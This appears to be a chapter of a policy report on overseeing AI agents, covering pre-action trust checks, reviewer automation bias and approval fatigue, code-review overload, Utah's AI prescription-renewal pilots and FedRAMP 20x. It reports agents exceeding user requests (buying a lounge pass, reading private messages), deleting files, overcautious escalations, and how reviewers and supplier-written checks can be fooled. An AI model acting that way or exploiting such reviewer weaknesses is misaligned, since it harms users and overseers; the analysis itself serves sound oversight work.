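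*Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (Sharma, Sharma and Sharma, 2026) describes another check that runs before an agent acts. TrustBench combines the agent's stated confidence, adjusted for how reliable such statements have been in the past, with checks on things like citations and the age of the evidence. The adjusted confidence has a weight of 0.3 and the other checks 0.7. Depending on the score, the software lets the action proceed, issues a warning or blocks it, usually in under 200 milliseconds.

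Sharma and colleagues state in their abstract that TrustBench reduced harmful actions by 87%. They first ran agents without the check and collected the actions they classified as harmful. With the check, the number fell to about 10–13% of that baseline. The 87% is therefore close to recall, the share of known harmful actions that a check blocks, so a check that blocked everything would score 100%. They report that agents still completed most tasks and that false blocks were rare when the rules matched the subject, but they don't give figures for either claim or say how many actions they tested.

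The tasks came from three sets of questions, on medicine, finance and common misconceptions. Harmful actions included unsafe dosage advice and false statements. These are mostly wrong answers rather than attacks. Applying one subject's rules to another raised the rate of harm by 25–35%. Someone buying such a check for an invoice agent would need to see it tested on invoices, including forged ones.

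### Why reviewers miss things

Automation bias is a tendency to rely too much on a machine's verdict or its account of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people checking an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, one participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a restaurant order and believed it, although the browser showed only two. When participants used the agent to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer.

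For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. Participants who missed an error were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the agent with the new display than with the old one. These estimates are imprecise because the study had only 12 participants. The study compared two displays, so it can't show how people would have judged the answers without any account from the agent.

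A larger experiment found similar overconfidence. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that the checks missed. Participants readily noticed the defects that made the checks fail but often missed the others, while remaining highly confident. A firm therefore can't rely on its reviewers to report which of their approvals are doubtful, and an attacker will try to make sure that every defect passes the checks.

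Approval fatigue is the loss of care that comes from answering too many requests. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the request showed a command without making its effect clear. In Anthropic's tester study, people refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Auto mode's block rate stayed the same throughout.

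That decline could also reflect the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an experiment published by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in 2005, people searching images for a target object missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A tester who has just seen 50 harmless commands is both more tired and less likely to expect a dangerous one, and Anthropic's results can't separate the two effects.

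Looking for an object in a picture differs from judging an agent, so the 30% doesn't carry over directly. When attackers are rare, most of a detector's alarms are false. If the effect does apply to judging agents, that rarity also makes the person who checks the alarms more likely to dismiss a true one.

### More changes than people can read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at a software company that tried to double its output with AI. In June 2025, the chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to merge twice as many pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company's total volume grew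 more, by a factor of 3.1, because the number of active developers also rose.

The number of people reviewing grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as much to review. The company turned to software for much of the work:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

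The number of pull requests had tripled, so these percentages don't mean that reviewers were doing less. The number that received a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that the reversal rate misses many defects. It would also miss an undiscovered backdoor. The results come from one company that was unusually enthusiastic about AI, and the researchers can't be sure how much of the extra output AI caused. The shortage of reviewers is easier to establish because it follows from the counts.

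Using AI to review code doesn't necessarily make it easier to handle more changes. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, found no sign that AI review had removed that difficulty. In the survey, 89% said they check whether an AI reviewer's comments are valid, which itself takes time. An organisation that plans to admit more agents also needs to plan its reviewers' hours, a staffing problem that banks face too when they open accounts.

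### Fewer requests, better chosen

Asking people for approval less often is an obvious way to reduce approval fatigue, and it saves time. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the earlier default. Whether people also make better decisions depends on which requests remain. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated sessions in which every request made the next approval more likely, and found that fewer requests helped only if the important ones remained.

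Even well-chosen approval requests may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve every action. Another saw only the ten that a language model had escalated, which included all seven unrequested ones. The last group set standing rules to allow, refuse or ask about each type of action.

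| | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Approval rate when asked about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| Model escalates some actions | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| User sets standing rules | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

Seven of the model's ten requests deserved refusal, so it had chosen them well, but people approved nearly half of those seven. Fatigue and rarity can't explain much of this, because the decisions took about two minutes in total and unrequested actions were common. Participants seem to have judged whether an action looked useful instead of whether anyone had asked for it. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since a user might be glad of the $12 travel insurance the assistant added. The standing rules did worst mainly because people chose "ask" for 81% of them and then approved most of what they were asked about. Yan also added people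 to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, which makes comparisons with that group less reliable.

The wording of a request may matter as much as its timing. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most approval requests in products showed only a raw command on a single line. An invoice agent's request should show that the agent will pay $18,000 to an account added yesterday and that the supplier's previous invoices used a different account, so that a clerk can act on it without understanding the command.

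### Planted cases, second reviewers and hidden scores

An organisation can measure its own reviewers by planting test cases in their ordinary work, as Anthropic did with its testers. If a reviewer examines 500 applications a year and one applicant in 1,000 is malicious, they would meet a real attacker about once every two years. With 25 planted cases a year, they would meet something malicious about every two weeks, which should also reduce the low-prevalence effect. The planted cases would take 12.5 hours a year at half an hour each. If the reviewer caught 40 of 50 over two years, their estimated recall would be 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%.

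That estimate covers only attacks like the planted ones, so the organisation would have to keep commissioning new kinds from a red team to learn about novel attacks. It must also make sure a planted agent never receives real access, even if the reviewer approves it.

Having two people review each case independently can help if they make different mistakes. If each catches 60% of attacks and their errors are unrelated, together they catch 84%. But if each also wrongly objects to 5% of harmless agents, rejecting every agent that either objects to would turn away nearly 10% of the harmless ones. The pair will also catch fewer attacks if both find the same ones difficult, as the testers and auto mode seem to have done. For an invoice agent, a security specialist and an accountant would probably make a better pair than two security specialists. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues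 gave the same task to two agents and trusted the answer more when they agreed, but two similar models can easily make the same error.

To limit automation bias, the organisation can hide the automated score until the reviewer has recorded a decision. Anthropic similarly removes the agent's explanations before its classifier examines an action. It found that including those explanations and the output of the agent's tools made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's instructions. A human reviewer could likewise look at the task and the agent's actions, decide, and then read the agent's explanation and the score. If the reviewer changes their mind, the record will show it.

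Hiding the score can leave the reviewer searching a long file for three suspicious lines that a scanner would have pointed out, though the reviewer can still use the scanner's help after making a first decision. Hiding the score also does little good if the reviewer receives only escalated cases, since they will know that the software found something wrong. Mixing in some of the agents that the software passed would prevent this. None of these experiments on agent reviewers tested planted cases, paired reviewers or hidden scores as remedies, so an organisation that adopts them should measure whether its reviewers catch more problems.

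## Utah's AI prescribing pilots: physicians review the first cases

Utah is letting AI agents renew prescriptions under a public plan that admits them in stages. At first, a physician checks every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. Later, physicians check renewals after the pharmacy has received them, and eventually they check only a sample. The results show how often physicians agree with an agent about ordinary patients, but not whether physicians notice attacks or would do so more often than an automated detector.

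### Setting a rule aside for one company

A Utah company that wants an AI system to authorise prescriptions needs relief from the state's licensing rules. It can get this through a regulatory mitigation agreement, which the Utah Code defines as one that lets a participant use AI despite a law or rule that might impede it, on conditions that include safeguards and reporting. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the AI office), created in 2024, negotiates these agreements. It can't grant one alone, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, because the agency that regulates the industry must also sign. For medicine, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing.

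The first such agreement for prescriptions went to Doctronic, which offers video visits with physicians and health information from an AI chatbot. The signed terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). For 12 months from October 2025, the licensing division would take no enforcement action over the AI's renewals as long as Doctronic followed the agreed procedure. Patients kept their right to sue. The AI office could end the agreement at any time and for any reason, so it could start with less certainty about the agent than it would need to grant a permanent licence.

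A patient who wants a renewal first verifies their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic's software compares the details with the patient's record from Surescripts, a network that shows which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. The AI then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they don't, or if the records conflict, it sends the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

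KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah* reported that the service went live in December. The Utah Department of Commerce made it public on January 6 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

### What the 250 counts

The agreement has three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
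| One | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before a prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Press accounts of the phases differ from the agreement as signed. Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that physicians had to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, but the agreement required review for the first 250 patients across all drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company would check 10% of cases in phase two. Under the agreement, phase two covered every decision for the next 1,000 patients, and the 10% sample applied in phase three.

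The state has since changed the first threshold. Each group of medicines now advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group, and the AI office must still approve the move. The office's FAQ describes the old threshold as 250 prescriptions in total, but the threshold in the signed text is a number of patients, who may each have several prescriptions.

The new rule is much stricter. Under the old one, most of the first 250 patients could have been renewing blood pressure pills, and the AI would still have advanced to the next phase for blood thinners and antidepressants. The drug list attached to the agreement has at least nine classes. If the new rule's groups match those classes, phase one requires at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions.

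Reviewing a set number of cases doesn't establish how well the agent must perform. The agreement lists three measures for phase one: the share of requests the AI approves, its rate of agreement with physicians, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy without a technical fault. It sets no pass mark for any of them. Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines, does set pass marks. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Fixing a pass mark in advance stops the company and the state from choosing a standard after they have seen the results.

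### The first five months

In May, the state published results from Doctronic's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, these percentages work out as follows:

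| | AI recommended renewal | AI escalated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First physician agreed | 655 | 193 | 848 |
| First physician disagreed | 65 | 87 | 152 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

Physicians therefore agreed with about 85% of the AI's decisions overall. In 65 of the disagreements, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before renewing. In the other 87, the patient had to wait for a physician, who then found the escalation unnecessary. The AI office called such caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

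Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there were 250 cases, about 180 of which were recommended renewals, the 95% interval around the 91% would run from about 86% to 94%. With 100 cases, it would run from about 83% to 96%.

The figure rises to 97% when disputed renewals get a second review. If the first physician asked for more information, a second physician examined the case, and the renewal counted as appropriate if either physician accepted it. This procedure can only raise the score, because no second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had approved.

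Of every 100 renewals the AI recommended, first physicians questioned nine, and second physicians accepted six of those nine. If second physicians are as strict as first ones, they would also have questioned about six of the 91 that first physicians approved, leaving only about 85 that both approved. The approval rate for the same renewals could therefore be 97%, 91% or 85%, depending on how many physicians review them and whose objections count. The two physicians would have agreed with each other in about 88 cases, close to the 91 in which the first physician agreed with the AI. This is consistent with the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, which states that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other.

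A disagreement doesn't necessarily endanger the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, says the office had received no reports of a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed its disagreements using a published risk scale, and none of the cases it reported ranked above "minor-to-moderate risk".

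### Who the reviewers work for, and what they can see

The physicians behind these results work for Doctronic, which would benefit from reaching phase two because the service is easier to sell when patients don't have to wait for a physician. Escalations can also cost the company money, because patients whom the AI doesn't clear can have a free video visit, for which Doctronic normally charges $39, according to Medical Economics. The AI office says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less, but the free visits seem to give Doctronic a reason to escalate less.

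None of this shows that the physicians were lenient. They questioned 9% of recommended renewals, so they weren't approving everything, and patients can still sue for malpractice. But the 9% objection rate doesn't measure how many unsafe renewals they missed, for the same reason that developers' approval rates didn't measure their recall. The physicians also saw the AI's recommendation, and automation bias may have led some of them to accept it too readily.

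The state has begun an independent evaluation, including outside validation of the reported data. Counting the agreements again would confirm the 91% agreement rate without testing the physicians' judgement. A better check would have outside physicians review a random sample of cases, including those Doctronic's physicians approved, without seeing the AI's recommendation.

Outside physicians would still need more information than the AI had. The reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate from what the AI had gathered, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains what that information leaves out. Surescripts shows which prescriptions a pharmacy filled. A full medical record may also show that the patient's kidneys are failing, that a hospital stopped the medicine last month or that the patient is pregnant. If the patient doesn't mention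 such a fact, the AI will miss it, and so will any physician, including an outside one, who reads only the AI's notes.

The memorandum considered requiring either access to the patient's full record or a free video visit before any renewal. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one of these and record their reasons if they decline. It noted that a requirement would limit access for some patients, since by one estimate 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It also argued that a requirement would add little safety, because the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. It justified the milder rule partly by the data the pilot would produce and partly by comparison with existing practice, since Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills based on dispensing records.

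That last argument is weak, because the same memorandum proposes that patients on certain blood thinners have current laboratory results on file, and that patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone have a blood test within 30 days of their first refill. Refilling some of the approved drugs evidently depends on information the AI might not have. The memorandum also acknowledges that a full record matters most for long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats.

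Human review did find one clear fault in the pilot, in its list of permitted drugs. Clinicians had vetted the list before launch and removed several riskier medicines. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards later raised concerns about some that remained, and after consulting clinical experts, the AI office proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, have since been removed. These experts were examining the agent's permissions rather than its decisions, so each correction applies to every future patient. However, pharmacists already knew these risks, so this isn't evidence that people recognise novel attacks.

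### How much a clean first phase can prove

Suppose that physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious failure. If each renewal has the same probability $p$ of a serious failure, the chance of seeing none in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that remains plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

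Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 clean cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, and after 250, about 1.2%. At that rate, an agent that handled 10,000 renewals a month would cause 120 serious failures a month. If phase two were also completed, with 1,250 clean cases in all, the limit would fall to 0.24%, or 24 failures a month.

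The rule holds only if reviewers notice every serious failure. If they notice only half, the failure rate could be as high as 2.4% even after 250 cases in which they found none. The rule also applies only to the kinds of case that reviewers have seen. If ten of the 250 renewals were for blood thinners, the failure rate for blood thinners could be as high as 26%. This is the best argument for Utah's decision to count each group of medicines separately.

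A pass mark for agreement has a similar problem with small samples. Imagine an agent with which physicians would agree 92% of the time in the long run, and a test that requires 95% agreement on 100 cases. The agent passes if physicians disagree with it no more than five times. The probability is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{100}{k}(0.08)^k(0.92)^{100-k}\approx 0.18.$$

An agent that falls short of the standard therefore has almost a one-in-five chance of passing. More cases make the test much more discriminating:

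| Cases in the test | Chance that a 92% agent passes | Chance that a 97% agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 92% |
| 300 | 3% | 98% |
| 500 | Under 1% | Over 99% |

Allowing repeated attempts would undo much of the benefit. If a company could take the 100-case test five times, each time with new patients, an agent that averages 92% would have about a 63% chance of passing at least once. An organisation setting such a test should fix the number of cases in advance and count all of them.

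A program can also agree with physicians often and still be dangerous. If physicians would approve 95% of all requests, a program that approved every request without reading it would score 95%. The rare patients who should be refused matter most, so a test needs a separate requirement for them. Some of Utah's later pilots have one, allowing no missed hard stops, which are conditions such as pregnancy that require the AI to refuse or escalate. But if only five of the first 100 patients have a hard stop, an AI that catches all five could still miss 45% of hard stops in the long run. Testers could add invented patients with these conditions, just as they could plant dangerous commands in a developer's work.

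Sampling in phase three is even less likely to catch rare errors. If an agent makes two harmful renewals in a month, a 10% sample has a 19% chance of including at least one, and a 5% sample has about a 10% chance. Sampling can reveal a fault that affects many patients, but the state will depend on pharmacists, patients and automatic alerts to catch isolated errors.

### Ordinary patients and attackers

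These calculations concern honest mistakes. Most Doctronic users want more of a medicine they already take and have good reason to answer truthfully. If one user in 10,000 were trying to manipulate the system, the first 250 cases would have only a 2.5% chance of including one. Physicians could therefore review all 250 perfectly and learn nothing about how the agent responds to manipulation.

Red teams test a system with attacks that don't come up in ordinary use. An outside team tested Doctronic this way and found potential vulnerabilities "under adversarial usage", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office responded that the pilot's guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users, and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation.

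The second half of that answer is stronger, because a fixed prohibition on certain drugs limits what an attacker can gain, as long as the AI can't override it. The first half concerns typical users, while a red team's findings concern atypical ones. The drug list still includes medicines that can hurt someone who takes them wrongly. In phase one, an attacker also has to get past a physician, who may or may not notice. In phase two, the medicine could reach the patient before any physician looks, so the same vulnerability would become more serious even if the software didn't change. The state would have good reason to require a new red-team test, with attacks the company hasn't seen, before it lets any group of medicines advance.

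The red team's result supports only part of the case for human review, by showing that people deliberately attacking an agent can find weaknesses that an agreement rate on ordinary cases wouldn't reveal. It is unclear from the status page how much of the testing was automated, whether the vulnerabilities were of a new kind, or whether Doctronic's physicians would have stopped the attacks.

### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

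On April 20, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. TechTarget reported that they had learned of the agreement only after the launch. They argued that renewing a prescription requires a clinician to reassess the patient, watch for side effects and interactions, and confirm the medicine still works.

The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Officials answered that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, that the AI had to carry out the checks the board described, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and objected that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting. They invited board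 members to help review the pilot's data and assess future proposals.

The state's reply was reasonable for phase one, because a physician must approve each renewal and can refuse it. But it didn't answer the objection to the later phases, when the AI will act first. The five-month results weren't yet public, and neither side could say how often a physician would accept the AI's reassessment.

The disagreement changed the process. The AI office's director, Zach Boyd, told Fierce Healthcare that his office and the board had since formed a joint working group, which now discusses new proposals before approval. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, wrote to the board with its own concerns and urged it to press for strong safeguards.

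Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warned of a different problem, "scope creep", in a commentary that TechTarget describes. This happens when a company changes an AI tool after it has been adopted, without the scrutiny the tool first received. One of Doctronic's founders has already told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it has been overly cautious, and another hopes to add injectable diabetes drugs once the system has proved safe.

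Both changes might benefit patients, but each would weaken the evidence from phase one. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that a cautious system recommended. If the company makes the system escalate fewer cases, the extra renewals will come from cases it used to escalate, and physicians agreed with 69% of those escalations. The state could require full review again for whatever a change affects, as a firm should repeat its checks when a supplier replaces an agent's model.

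Mello also considered Doctronic's liability for errors unclear. The company's terms of service disclaimed liability for medical malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In its May memorandum, the AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. Companies in the program must now carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. Liability partly serves the purpose of a deposit, since it gives the company something to lose if it expands too quickly.

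### The October pilots

On October 5, Utah announced three more clinical pilots. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes them:

| Pilot | What the AI may do | Who reviews its work at first |
|---|---|---|
| August AI | Renew existing, non-controlled medicines for stable adults | Licensed prescribers |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose mild to moderate acne and prescribe creams and other topical treatments | Two physicians for every prescription |
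| Expect Fitness | Assign diagnosis codes from a questionnaire and plan pelvic floor exercises for women | Licensed physical therapists |

August AI's task is similar to Doctronic's. Its system verifies the patient's identity, compares the request with Surescripts data, and screens for drug interactions, gaps in treatment and suicidal thoughts. It can't prescribe a new medicine or change a dose. In the first phase, prescribers review its renewals before they are issued, and in later phases they review them afterwards.

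Nolla's agent has more freedom because it can begin a treatment. It scores the severity of a patient's acne from photographs of the face taken at five angles and chooses from a short list of medicines. The state limits the possible harm by excluding pills, children, pregnant patients and severe cases. The wrong acne cream usually causes a small problem that the patient can reverse by stopping, so acne is a sensible condition for testing an agent that diagnoses.

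Nolla also faces clearer conditions than Doctronic did. At first, two physicians must approve each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. To advance, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement between the AI and the reviewing physicians, no missed hard stops, and the AI office's approval. In its FAQ, the office requires "hundreds of cases" for this, which is much safer than 100. In the next phase, physicians review every case after the prescription is sent. In the final phase, they review at least 10% of cases each month and every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement.

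Requiring approval from both physicians is stricter than the rule behind Doctronic's 97%, where one approval out of two was enough. Having two opinions on every case also produces better data, because it shows how often physicians disagree when the AI hasn't prompted a dispute. The FAQ calls the two physicians independent but doesn't say whether that means independent of each other or of Nolla. Two Nolla employees who work separately can catch each other's mistakes, but they aren't independent of the company.

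Whether an agent passes can also depend on how agreement is defined. Doctronic's 91% would fail both Nolla's 95% test and Legion's 98% test, while its 97% would pass Nolla's but fail Legion's. A company that could choose its own definition could therefore sometimes pass a test it would otherwise fail. The pilots involve different medical decisions, so this comparison doesn't rank the three agents.

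*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that the new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. That is correct for most patients in Nolla's final phase, since up to 90% of routine cases would fall outside the sample selected for review.

The state is also relying less on the companies' own accounts. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported that the October announcement included outside evaluators. Third parties approved by the AI office will vet new proposals on clinical and technical grounds. For pilots such as Nolla's and Expect Fitness's, auditing firms and academic health organisations will examine de-identified records of the AI's decisions and stress-test its guardrails. A company must report a severe adverse event within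 24 hours, and the agent then goes back to full human review. This rule is a useful addition to staged admission because it provides a way to reduce an agent's freedom after it has been granted.

In its slides, the state asked the Medical Licensing Board to help assess about 40 new pilot proposals. Most applicants revise their plans several times before approval.

### Prices, delays and the current phase

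Doctronic charged patients $4 per renewal at the start of the pilot. Medical Economics reported that the fee covered identity checks and the retrieval of medical records, so it evidently wasn't meant to pay for a physician's time. The company hasn't published the cost of a review. If one cost as much as a $39 video visit, which is probably too high for reading a file, the physicians' work would cost:

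| Amount of review | Cost |
|---|---|
| First 250 patients, one renewal each | $9,750 |
| First 1,250 patients, one renewal each | $48,750 |
| 250 prescriptions in each of nine medication groups | $87,750 |
| 10% of later renewals, averaged over all of them | $3.90 per renewal |

Even at this high price, a company that expects many thousands of customers could afford the initial review. It could not offer a $4 renewal if physicians reviewed every case permanently, and reviewing a 10% sample would roughly double that price. Nolla's use of two physicians in its first phase would double the cost of each review.

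The delay caused by physician review is harder to measure. The AI office's memorandum says that a new patient in Utah may wait weeks or months for an ordinary appointment, and that an AI could cut the wait for an eligible renewal to minutes. In phase one, however, the patient also has to wait for a physician to approve the renewal. The agreement makes the time from request to pharmacy a benchmark only in phase three, after most of that review has ended. Measuring it from the start would have shown how much delay the review caused.

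Staged admission has also taken longer than the size of the first phase might suggest. Seven months into the partnership, Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic was still in phase one. The most recent accounts don't report that any medication group has moved to phase two. The three October pilots begin with full review, which Holland & Knight described on November 2 as still to come. Doctronic's original 12 months ended in late October, when the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it still had to decide whether to continue the pilot.

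## FedRAMP 20x: automated evidence in place of document review

Utah's physicians review an AI's decisions in phases, whereas the US government's main check on the AI services it rents is on how well the supplier protects the service and the data in it. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), part of the government's purchasing agency, the General Services Administration (GSA), makes this check for cloud services, meaning software and computing power that a company runs on its own machines and customers reach over the internet. For most of its roughly 15 years, FedRAMP relied on people reading documents. In March 2025, GSA announced a new route called 20x, in which software gathers most of the evidence and keeps it up to date.

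### The document route and its backlog

FedRAMP calls the older route Rev5, after the fifth revision of a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A supplier had to write a package of hundreds or thousands of pages, hire an outside assessor and find an agency willing to sponsor it by granting the first authorisation, according to FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026). FedRAMP's reviewers considered the package only after these steps. Many suppliers never found a sponsor, because the sponsoring agency took on so much of the work.

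FedRAMP (2025) described itself as "operating in crisis" in October 2024. Final reviews were taking more than a year, nearly 90 services were waiting, and FedRAMP planned to finish 50 in the next 12 months. A newcomer that found a sponsor could expect the whole process to take two to three years. A software industry group also complained that significant changes to approved services took four to 12 months to approve, which kept agencies from getting current software.

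FedRAMP cleared this backlog while still reading documents. Federal News Network's *FedRAMP putting final pieces in place for major modernization effort* (2026) reports that, according to director Pete Waterman, the programme had more than 80 staff in late 2024 but fewer than 20 working on assessments. He moved almost everyone onto final assessment. Six months later the backlog was gone, and by September 2025 the average review took less than 30 days. Automation can't explain much of this, because 131 of the 144 services authorised that year came through the older route, though FedTech's *FedRamp 20x Opens the Door to Fast Access to Secure Services* (2026) gives it part of the credit.

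FedRAMP's board had also let reviewers stop trying to eliminate all risk and instead check that agencies had the information they needed to judge it. A narrower review takes less time, but FedRAMP hasn't reported whether the faster reviews miss more faults. FedRAMP could test this by planting faults in a few packages.

FedRAMP can move only so many staff onto reviews. By September 2025, it had 28 employees after losing more than 50 in a year, according to MeriTalk's *Waterman Teases New ‘FedRAMP Cybersecurity Service’ for 2026* (2026). FedRAMP wants to offer agencies thousands of services, and at 144 a year, adding 2,000 would take about 14 years.

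### One indicator, from requirement to verdict

Under 20x, a supplier shows that it meets a set of key security indicators, each of which describes an outcome. One indicator requires secure passwordless login where feasible, and otherwise strong passwords with a second proof of identity that a fake login page can't steal. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) links this indicator to the older controls it covers.

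The supplier then needs evidence. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes how its customers can produce it with software that queries their systems, matches each result to an indicator and calculates the percentage of checks that passed. The software writes the results in one format for machines and another for people, and publishes them where reviewers can see them.

If 396 of a supplier's 400 accounts meet the login requirement, it scores 99%. The other four might be forgotten test accounts that can't reach anything important, or they might belong to administrators who can read every customer's data, in which case most of the danger is in the 1% that failed. The score is the same either way, so somebody has to look at the four accounts.

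The supplier enters its evidence in a security decision record. Under the 2026 rules, the record must confirm that the supplier's measures satisfy the indicator, that any automation is accurate and sufficient, and that the measures work as intended. At the level formerly called moderate, FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) also requires a summary of each metric for the past 30 days and for up to a year. A year of measurements gives reviewers a chance to see a week-long lapse that a yearly audit could easily miss.

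According to FedRAMP, each indicator in the first 20x pilot received a status of True, False or Partial, with supporting evidence and an outside assessor's explanation of the approach. The current rules also require independent verification and validation. But they set no numerical pass mark for most indicators, and FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* guidance is "intentionally vague" about what suppliers should do to meet them. People still make most of the judgements about whether the largely automated evidence is good enough.

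Some indicators are hard to automate, such as whether the supplier has enough staff and money for security. FedRAMP accepted written statements about this at the low level, but at the moderate level it wanted automated proof that security staff take part in everyday operations. Software can count the changes a security engineer approved, but that count has the same weakness as developers' approval rates, since it doesn't show whether the engineer would have stopped a bad change. According to AWS, the second pilot required automated validation for at least 70% of indicators.

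### Reviewing the checks instead of the results

The supplier usually writes these checks and runs them on its own systems. It could carelessly write a check that tests the wrong thing, or dishonestly write one that always passes, and publishing the results every hour wouldn't fix either problem.

An assessor can catch this by reading the code behind the checks. FedRAMP (2026) lists this among the practices that significantly sped up reviews in its second pilot, along with clear definitions of what counts as a failure. It saves reviewers time because one careful reading applies to every later run until the code changes. A firm buying an invoice agent could likewise examine the tests behind its supplier's results. As with skills that changed after approval, the firm would need to know when the tests changed.

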